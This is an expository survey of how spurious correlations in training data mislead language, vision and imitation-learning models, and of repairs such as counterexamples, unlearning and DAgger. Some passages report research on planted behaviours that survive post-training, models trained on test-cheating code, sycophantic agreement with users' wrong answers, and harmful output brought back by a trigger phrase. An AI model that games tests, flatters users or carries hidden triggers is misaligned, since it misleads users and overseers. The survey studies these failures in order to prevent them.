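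Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied a cue that arose by accident in MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, and when the two share most of their words, the answer is usually yes. Another team had built a test called HANS to detect models that rely on this cue. One of its pairs is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first doesn't imply it.

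MNLI contains only 727 counterexamples in which every word overlaps and the answer is no, about 0.2% of the data. Even so, the early language model BERT scored 62.5% on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, and RoBERTa, a larger model with more pretraining, scored 77.1%. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

To test whether the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs without an implication, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The pretrained models had evidently learned from rare counterexamples and needed them to do well on HANS. However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that the 727 clearest cases alone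 were enough.

Longer training also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The size of the training pushes suggests why. Suppose 990 examples follow a cue, 10 contradict it, and a model that relies entirely on the cue gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.99. Each example that follows the cue then pushes the model towards the right answer with a strength of 0.01, and each counterexample with a strength of 0.99, so each group's pushes total 9.9. In a simple classifier with one weight for the cue and one for the true feature, the two groups' pushes cancel on the cue's weight and add up on the true feature's weight. Continued training therefore moves the model towards the true rule, provided that the model can already detect the true feature and doesn't memorise the ten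 exceptions instead.

Results were much worse on a second dataset, QQP, which has 364,000 pairs of questions labeled by whether they mean the same thing. Pairs with the same words usually do, and only 247 pairs have identical words but different meanings. PAWS, which tests whether models rely on this cue, includes the pair "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretrained models scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS.

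The number of counterexamples needed to overcome a cue depends on how hard the true rule is to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates. The models had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, where the sentences are longer and more complex.

### Why balancing a dataset can't remove every cue

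If counterexamples are rare, a developer can add more of them, or delete examples that follow the cue, until the cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't be done for all cues at once. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
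| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise pairs of words, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To balance the pairs too, the developer would have to add a copy of each phrase with the opposite label, which would leave no relation between phrases and labels for the model to learn.

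This is a good argument against trying to remove every correlation, though not against balancing a particular cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing helps with some cues. But the true rule is also a correlation between words and labels, so somebody has to decide which correlations are spurious.

They add that some imperfect correlations are worth learning. An elephant is normally taller than a zebra, and a model should assume so unless the text describes a tiny elephant. A dataset with as many tiny elephants as ordinary ones would remove this useful default.

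Some dataset makers use a model to search for cues, deleting every example that it solves too easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which stronger models find subtler cues and dataset makers respond with stronger filters. On HellaSwag, a filtered test, the best score rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. That rise fits their account, but the newer models may also have understood the texts better.

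### When training includes rejected answers

Negative examples might matter more for language models that write free text than for the classifiers in these experiments, since free text usually has more than one good answer. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), two methods that also learn from rejected answers. Setlur and colleagues also used DPO. KTO uses single answers marked as good or bad instead of DPO's pairs.

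They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the mathematics task, correct solutions to word problems contained certain common words or had answers from 1 to 5. In the document task, which asks questions about a passage, correct answers contained a keyword or a date, came from the later part of the passage, or were always "no answer". In the instruction task, the model wrote text under given constraints, and correct responses ended each sentence with a special word or used a vocabulary of three words. Each pattern appeared in 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in percent, with the 10% result first.

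| Pattern in the correct answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
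| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Instructions: word limit and special ending | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Instructions: banned word and special ending | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

The methods that use rejected answers did much better than supervised fine-tuning in mathematics. On the document task, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on all four datasets at the 10% level and on three of the four at the 90% level. The exception was the dataset in which nearly all the correct answers were "no answer". On two of the instruction datasets, most models failed almost completely with every method.

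Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of pattern. But the large gaps between methods already exist when only 10% of the data contain the pattern, and raising the share to 90% often changes little. These gaps may have more to do with how strongly each method changed the models. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one pass at 0.000005. At the 10% level, both preference methods scored between 30.2% and 31.1% on all four document datasets, as one would expect if training had barely altered the models. Such small changes would also explain why models trained with these methods kept their skill at mathematics. Scores from before training, or after training without a planted pattern, would help settle this, but the study includes neither.

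The experiment's design also made the rejected answers a poor remedy. The correct answers contained the cue and the rejected ones lacked it, so penalising the rejected answers favoured the cue even more. If DPO compares a right answer that contains an irrelevant date with a wrong answer that doesn't, the model can lower its loss by making dates more likely. If both answers contain a date, the upward and downward pushes on it roughly cancel, and the model has to rely on some other difference. If the wrong answers contain dates more often than the right ones, the model learns to avoid dates, which is equally spurious.

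A negative example therefore counts against a cue only if it contains the cue. Some rejected answers do, including a published one from the instruction task that ends one of its two sentences with the special word "upon". However, the prompt in that example asks for sentences that end in "upon", so the supposed cue is part of a correct answer. An example from the date dataset has the same weakness, because it asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, and a good answer needs a date.

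### Repair with more correct examples

Counterexamples might also repair a model that has already learned a cue. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues tested this without new data in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019). They first trained on MNLI a simple model that ignores word order, and recorded the 63,390 "forgettable" examples that it either never got right or got right and later got wrong. Because a simple model relies heavily on cues, this set includes many counterexamples, which can therefore be found without knowing the cue in advance.

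Next, they fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, and then again on only the forgettable examples. The table compares this with using the same number of random examples in the second round.

| Second round | Ordinary MNLI test | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |

On the question pairs, the same procedure raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% and lowered it on the ordinary test from 90.9% to 89.0%. The second round of training used examples that were correct, apart from labelling errors, and that the model had already seen. It still weakened the cue because it gave the counterexamples more weight.

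Some of the gain from the second round may come from cancelling the old word-overlap cue instead of learning what the sentences mean. In the full MNLI dataset, pairs in which one sentence implies the other share more words on average than other pairs, but in the forgettable set they share fewer, so the second round contains a mild cue in the opposite direction. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found that models trained only on forgettable examples did poorly, so the counterexamples can't replace the rest of the data.

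Ordinary post-training doesn't select examples in this way. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted unwanted behaviours in a small share of language models' pretraining data, then applied standard post-training with demonstrations and preferences. Most of the planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards. Clean examples unrelated to a planted behaviour provide little training signal to change it.

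### Removing a pattern or only its influence

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tried a repair that takes less computation. The last layer of an image classifier works much like the simple cow classifier described earlier, adding up weighted features that the earlier layers compute. The researchers retrained only this last layer, using a small dataset in which the cue didn't predict the label. This matched much more elaborate methods on standard tests such as Waterbirds. The earlier layers must already have computed features that distinguish the birds, and the main fault was that the last layer gave the background too much weight.

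Retraining the last layer removes the background's influence on the answer, but the earlier layers don't change, so the network still detects the background as well as before. More training on pictures where the background predicts the label could presumably restore that influence.

Mitchell and colleagues also retrain only the last layer, but they don't need a dataset without the cue. They train two classifiers side by side. One trains normally and tends to pick up the cue. The other also learns the labels, but training penalises it for depending on the same features as the first. Mitchell and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on Waterbirds and CelebA. The method assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the true rule. If the true rule were easier, the normal classifier would learn it, and the penalty would steer the other classifier away from it.

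Unlearning uses negative examples to weaken the pattern directly. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that aren't there. In one version, the researchers erase an object from a picture and ask the model whether the picture contains that object. Training lowers the probability of "yes" on these pictures while preserving correct answers on pictures that show the object.

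A plain penalty on a wrong answer is weakest when the model is most wrong, and it keeps pushing hard after the error has nearly gone, which can damage the model. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether an empty meadow contains a cow. Training on the correct answer, "no", pushes the score of "yes" down by 0.9, whereas penalising "yes" pushes it down by only 0.1. Once the probability of "yes" has fallen to 0.1, training on the correct answer pushes the score down by 0.1 and the penalty pushes it down by 0.9.

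The paper also tests a version called negative preference optimization, which shrinks the penalty as the wrong answer becomes less likely. In its simplest setting, it multiplies the penalty by 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the wrong answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the wrong answer's probability falls to a tenth of its original value.

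According to the paper, unlearning reduced imaginary objects and other errors caused by the background in several models, mostly without harming their general performance. But a picture of an empty meadow with the answer "no" is also an ordinary positive example, and the version that erases objects includes some such examples. Showing that the penalty matters would require a comparison with ordinary training on the same pictures and the answer "no". The method also leaves the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so the background features remain available, as they do after last-layer retraining.

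### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way across different samples or different wordings of a question, without needing correct answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether this weakens planted patterns. To plant one of these patterns, they fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. They then had each model answer new prompts, trained it on its own answers, and tested it on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern.

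Five methods differed in how they produced the answers. One drew three answers and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability, and another kept an answer only if the model gave the same one in a different format. The ambiance pattern weakened in half of the 173 runs, as expected by chance, and no method changed the pattern's strength by as much as four percentage points on average.

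This is roughly what one would expect from training that copies frequencies. When a model trains on random samples of its own answers, each answer's share of the data equals, on average, the probability the model already gives it, so the training leaves a wrong rule about as strong as before. Selecting among the answers changes these shares, but it helps only if it favours answers that follow the true rule.

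Another planted pattern grew stronger in some models after training meant to remove it. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 20 problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user is always right in these examples, so a model could give the same responses by checking the answer or by agreeing with the user. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, and consistency training reduced this habit in only 25% of 174 runs. It raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in two Llama models without instruction training, but hardly changed it in the instruction-trained versions.

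When models instead trained on one answer per prompt with no selection or revision, the habit didn't grow. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the increase to how the consistency methods select or revise answers.

Two other methods use pairs of prompts in which one prompt has a misleading feature and the other doesn't. Bias-augmented consistency training trains the model to give matching outputs on the two prompts, and activation consistency training does the same for its internal activations. On the restaurant reviews, matching outputs weakened the pattern by 13.2 points on average and matching activations strengthened it by 9.5 points. With 20 runs each, neither result was statistically significant.

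Both methods also seem to have damaged the models. Averaged over all the planted patterns, the models scored 26% on the multiple-choice test MMLU after output matching and 28% after activation matching, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that rated reviews at random would follow the ambiance pattern less often, so a weaker pattern doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned to judge reviews better.

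### Keeping a model from learning the pattern

Preventing a model from learning an unwanted pattern may be easier than removing it later. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested several ways to use feedback during pretraining. In the most successful method, a program scores each piece of text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learns to predict the bad text, but only after the "bad" marker, and users of the finished model always supply the "good" marker. This method reduced unwanted output, such as toxic text, more than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

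Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The developer changes the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on the same collection of restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned a Llama model on reviews with the same ambiance pattern and tested it on reviews with the opposite one. Some training prompts told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance.

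The best such instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. An instruction that ratings don't depend on the topic made little difference when it was added only at test time.

In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that cheat by returning the expected value for a visible test case. The training prompts asked for code that would pass that case and fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before any fine-tuning. It apparently learned useful things from the bad programs, such as how to format code, without making cheating its usual behaviour.

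Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simpler demonstration in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without them.

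Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model starts its answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 normally and 0.95 when told to speak Spanish. Training on a Spanish example then pushes the first word up by 0.99 without the instruction but by only 0.05 with it. In an experiment that supports this explanation, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation after this training but not before.

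Inoculation uses no negative examples or counterexamples, but the developer has to know the pattern and describe it well. In a test similar to the one with greatest common divisors, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The restaurant-review experiments compare prevention and repair only roughly, because the consistency methods that failed to weaken the ambiance pattern used no counterexamples. A fairer test would give one model inoculation prompts and another a second round of training on reviews that break the pattern.

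An inoculated model can also retain the unwanted behaviour and show it under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training prompts that described the model as malicious and evil largely prevented this side effect. But the harmful answers could return when a test prompt included the sentence "You write insecure code", which was in none of the training prompts.

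## Experiments on copying actions in driving and robotics

A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows fails only when someone shows it a case such as a cow on sand, whereas a driving model creates such cases itself because its actions affect what its camera records next. A correlation that held throughout the demonstrations can therefore break as soon as the model starts driving, even if the roads and weather stay the same.

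*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network learns to drive by predicting a person's actions from pictures of the windshield and the dashboard. The light is on in nearly every picture where the person is braking, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings very well. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, and the network brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts braking for a pedestrian. This mistake, treating an effect of braking as its cause, is an example of causal confusion. The same network with the dashboard covered would have to rely on seeing the pedestrian, so it would drive better despite having less information.

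The recordings do contain counterexamples. When the driver first presses the brake, the light is still off in the picture, and the correct action is to brake. But if the driver brakes for 50 pictures in a row, the rule gets the other 49 right. Held-out recordings of the same driver contain the same small share of counterexamples, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem either.

### Adding the previous action to the input

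De Haan and his co-authors deliberately produced this kind of failure in five tasks. Two were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The researchers trained two sets of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations. One set received the previous action along with the usual observations, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit drawn on the screen in the games. For the other set, the researchers replaced the extra number with random noise and drew no digit on the screen.

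All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Networks that were not given the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. On Pong, a developer choosing between the two networks by validation loss would have picked the one given the previous action, which had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

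De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One version also received the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
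| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The version with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove just over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts vary so much that this difference alone would be weak evidence, but the version with history did worse on all three driving measures. The table doesn't show which cue in the history caused the worse driving.

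To find the inputs that matter, de Haan and his co-authors trained a network that also receives a mask, a list of ones and zeros that switches each input on or off. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, or eight for the three inputs in MountainCar. Training uses random masks, so the finished network contains a policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) for each one. Demonstrations alone can't settle which mask is right, so the researchers tried two kinds of intervention:

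- **Expert queries.** They run the network under various masks, pick the situations in which the masks disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. Masks that agree with the expert become more likely.
- **Policy execution.** They let the network play whole episodes under different masks. Masks that earn a higher total score become more likely, and no expert is needed.

Within tens of episodes, policy execution brought the scores on MountainCar and Hopper close to those of networks that never saw the previous action. It also worked well on Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. A low score in policy execution is a negative signal, but it is needed only to select among policies the network has already learned from positive examples.

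The method depends on inputs that can be switched off separately. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the score after policy execution fell from −137 to −145, and the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

### The copycat problem

A network can copy its previous action without an explicit record of it if the last few pictures show what that action was. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. In a recording of this, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts every action except one. If the recording has 200 pictures, the rule is right 99.5% of the time, but a car that follows it never moves off.

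The researchers looked for this habit in six simulated robots, whose policies saw the current observation and the one before. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The average squared error on Humanoid was 0.018 for the cloned policy and 0.693 for the expert, and on HalfCheetah it was 0.030 and 0.098. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Six tasks is a small sample, and failure could cause some of the predictability, since a robot that has fallen over may also act predictably. But the failures look like copying. A walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah robots never started to move.

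Removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of what predicts the next one, since the two are usually alike. Wen and colleagues instead train the policy's internal features against a second network, which learns to predict the previous action from those features and the correct next action. The features then lose only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. This improved performance without new demonstrations, expert queries or trial runs, but the researchers had to know in advance which cue to remove.

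In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) studied a similar failure in CARLA, a driving simulator, where cars trained by imitation often stay stopped after halting at a traffic light. Pressing the accelerator more readily prevents some of these stalls but causes more collisions, so they measured both. Their method compresses the scene into 128 variables, keeps the two whose past values help predict the car's speed, and uses those to set the speed. They report over 75% fewer stalls and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. The selection test identifies true causes only if the data include everything else that affects the speed. Otherwise, a variable such as a brake light could pass the test without affecting the speed.

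Varying where demonstrations start can also expose a misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. Their method hides an input unless some feature of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a true cause, though it may keep misleading inputs. The method needs no expert queries or rewards, but they test it only on two simple control tasks.

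### Why small errors can compound

A policy that relies on no spurious pattern at all still makes occasional mistakes, and one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε in situations that the expert also encounters. In the worst case, a single wrong action takes the learner somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. The probability that this has happened by step *t* is at most *t*ε, so the expected number of wrong actions is at most

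$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's extra cost is at most *T*²ε if each step costs between 0 and 1. The table applies this bound to a task with 100 steps.

| Effect of a mistake | Expected mistakes if ε = 1% | Expected mistakes if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
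| None on later steps | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reverses every later answer until the next mistake reverses them back | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| Makes every later step wrong | 37.2 | 4.9 |
| Upper bound, *T*²ε | 100 | 10 |

At a 1% error rate, the bound is useless, because nobody can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. It is more informative at 0.1%, where the true worst case is about half the bound. At that rate, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes in the worst case, from 4.9 to 18.8, so the growth is close to quadratic.

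### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

The bound grows so fast because the demonstrations contain only situations that the expert gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to fill the gap:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
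2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner's error rate in its own situations is ε, its extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uT*ε. Suppose a wrong turn of the wheel adds at most as much cost as three bad steps when an expert driver takes over. Over 100 steps at a 1% error rate, the bound is then 3 instead of 100.

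This linear growth depends on two assumptions. The expert must be able to recover from a wrong action with little added loss. If a wrong action sends the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. Some available policy must also predict the expert's actions well in all the situations the learners visited. These situations may be harder than the ones the expert visits, so the two values of ε aren't directly comparable.

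In a racing game whose track floats in space, Ross and colleagues found that training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the learner's falls. The laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, and training on more of the expert's games didn't help. With DAgger, Mario got stuck early in training, so the expert's answers included jumps from right next to an obstacle, and later policies learned to get free.

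DAgger helped much less in a handwriting test, where a program reads a word one letter at a time and uses each guess to help with the next. Ordinary training reached 83.6% accuracy and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, since the picture of the next letter stays the same.

### When demonstrations alone are enough

In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues argued that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound. The bound is stated for a fixed ε, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which can lower ε.

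A simple case shows how a bound on the learner's error can be independent of episode length. The expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner chooses among *N* policies, including the expert's, picking one that reproduces all *n* demonstrations exactly. A policy that departs from the expert in a share δ of episodes has probability (1 − δ)ⁿ of reproducing them all, so the chance that any such policy does so is at most *N*(1 − δ)ⁿ. With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, this is below 1% if δ is 1.9%. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly behaves exactly like the expert in over 98% of episodes, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

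This reply holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and the set of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task. The second condition is reasonable if the same network acts at every step. Foster and colleagues' result is for training with the logarithmic loss used for language models, and experts who vary their actions require more demonstrations. In the simple case, a copycat policy would fail the exact test because it makes a mistake when the light turns green. In practice, training may not eliminate the copycat policy, because a network that is right 99.5% of the time already has a low average loss.

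The argument also holds only if the learner can match actions exactly. It can match "brake" but not a steering angle of exactly 2 degrees, so every angle it chooses counts as an error if only exact matches are correct. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step would reach almost 14 after 100 steps.

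The proof uses two physical systems, each with its own expert. Both systems settle after a disturbance if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which system it faces, so if it imitates the expert closely, it will make one of the systems unstable. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic policies and those that add the same random noise everywhere. It applies to any algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, including reinforcement learning without new trials, so a different loss on the same demonstrations wouldn't help.

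Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid exponential growth in error. In a simulation of their difficult system, plain cloning drifted badly. Diffusion policies, which can represent more complicated distributions over actions, did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions without observing the system in between did better still. Doing nothing was worse at first but eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself. Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues two of these remedies, arguing that no change to the learning procedure alone can avoid the exponential growth. If the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this growth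 in general.

### Shortcuts in generalist robot policies

More recent robot policies learn many tasks at once from very large collections of recordings and take instructions in words. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three such policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

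The collection consists of many smaller datasets, each recorded in a few places with a few tasks, so a camera angle or a table can reveal which dataset a picture comes from and therefore which tasks are likely. Xing and his co-authors measure this with a score from 0 to 1. For two datasets with no camera angle or task in common, the score is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variety of angles and tasks within the datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one angle and one task, *C* is 0 and the score is 1. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, *C* is 8 and the score is ⅓. The score is lower in the second case because the angle still identifies the dataset but only narrows the task to four possibilities.

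Results from simulated experiments were mostly consistent with this. A wider range of camera angles within each dataset reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three models tested. But this variety helps only if the angle doesn't predict the task. When the researchers increased the number of angles from two to ten by giving each task its own, one model's success on new combinations of angle and task fell to zero.

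They then tested a real robot arm running π₀, a policy already pretrained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on one task recorded from camera position A and another from position B. When they gave it the second task's instruction with the camera at position A, it carried out the first task. They tried two fixes. The first added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, from both positions. The second used an image model to generate each recording's view from the other position. The shortcut score in the table is a human judgement of how strongly the robot followed the camera position instead of the instruction.

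| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The two original tasks | 0.6 | 20% |
| With the third task from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task contradicts the rule "position A means the first task" without supplying either missing combination. The robot now has to do two different things from position A, and only the instruction distinguishes them. The third task's examples are positive ones chosen to break the correlation. The repaired policies also had more training data than the original one, but Xing and colleagues' simulated result with ten angles suggests that the arrangement of the data matters as well as the amount.

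### Demonstrations that never include a recovery

An expert that almost always succeeds can still be a poor teacher. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Friday's entry in a simulated robotics competition, where the team came second of 16. The teacher was a program with access to the simulator's exact state, while the student received only a camera image, its joint positions and a code for the instruction. The team traced the student's failures to the teacher's habits.

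The teacher held a letter-shaped peg still for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. The student had no memory, so it couldn't track how long it had been holding the peg. It learned to hold still and kept doing so. One version failed in all 240 attempts. The team fixed the stalls by limiting waits to three steps and having the teacher let go as soon as the peg was in place.

In another task, the teacher always began pushing a switch from 4 cm above the contact point. The student learned to move 4 cm rather than to the switch, so when it started 10 mm off, it finished 11 mm off. Varying the teacher's starting height made the student rely on the image. This change, together with shorter waits and twice as much data, raised successes from 439 to 497 out of 500.

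The teacher also held every peg exactly where it intended to, whereas the student's grip was often a few millimetres off. The student then pressed the peg down 6 to 13 mm away from a slot with only 4 mm of clearance, and it had never seen how to recover. The team made the teacher's grip less exact and had it deliberately make some bad approaches and then recover. They also let the student act until it got into trouble, then had the teacher take over. The table shows how the student's performance changed.

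| Training episodes | Main change in the data | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,541 | Plain demonstrations | 13 |
| 4,067 | Imperfect grips, staged errors and takeovers | 34 |
| 3,818 | Shorter waits, earlier release and noise in the descent | 61 |
| 5,358 | Takeovers that continue from the current height | 71 |

The third version did much better than the second with 6% fewer episodes, so the amount of data can't explain that gain. But Team Friday often changed several things at once, and the first version also had a slightly different network.

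None of this training marks an action as wrong. The loss covers only the recoveries and not the staged errors, the takeover recordings include only the teacher's actions, and the team kept only episodes that ended in success. DAgger also trains on positive examples, which are the expert's answers in situations the learner reached by itself, as in on-policy distillation. Step-level penalties helped in mathematics, but a driver who has drifted towards the edge of the road needs to know which way to steer, and penalizing one wrong angle doesn't identify the right one. For robots that never see a recovery, interaction is often the more direct solution, though somebody has to let the learner make mistakes and know how to correct them.

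Corrections can also conflict with the original demonstrations. Team Friday's teacher at first raised the arm by 2 cm whenever it took over, while the demonstrations moved straight down. In 48 of 83 failures, the student hovered 1.5 to 2 cm above the peg, where the upward and downward motions it had learned cancelled out.

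## What natural datasets and deployed systems show

In the driving and robotics experiments, researchers could often trace a failure to the demonstrations because they had chosen or altered those demonstrations. Researchers don't plant the errors in web text, hospital archives or loan records. Studies of such data show which errors occur in practice and how much harm they do. They can seldom show that a lack of negative examples caused an error, because they rarely include a second model that differs only in having been trained on negative examples too.

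### Misconceptions in web text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat falsehoods that people often write. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition, and each is one that some people would answer wrongly. If models learn to reproduce how often claims appear in their training text, those that predict web text better should repeat popular misconceptions more often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

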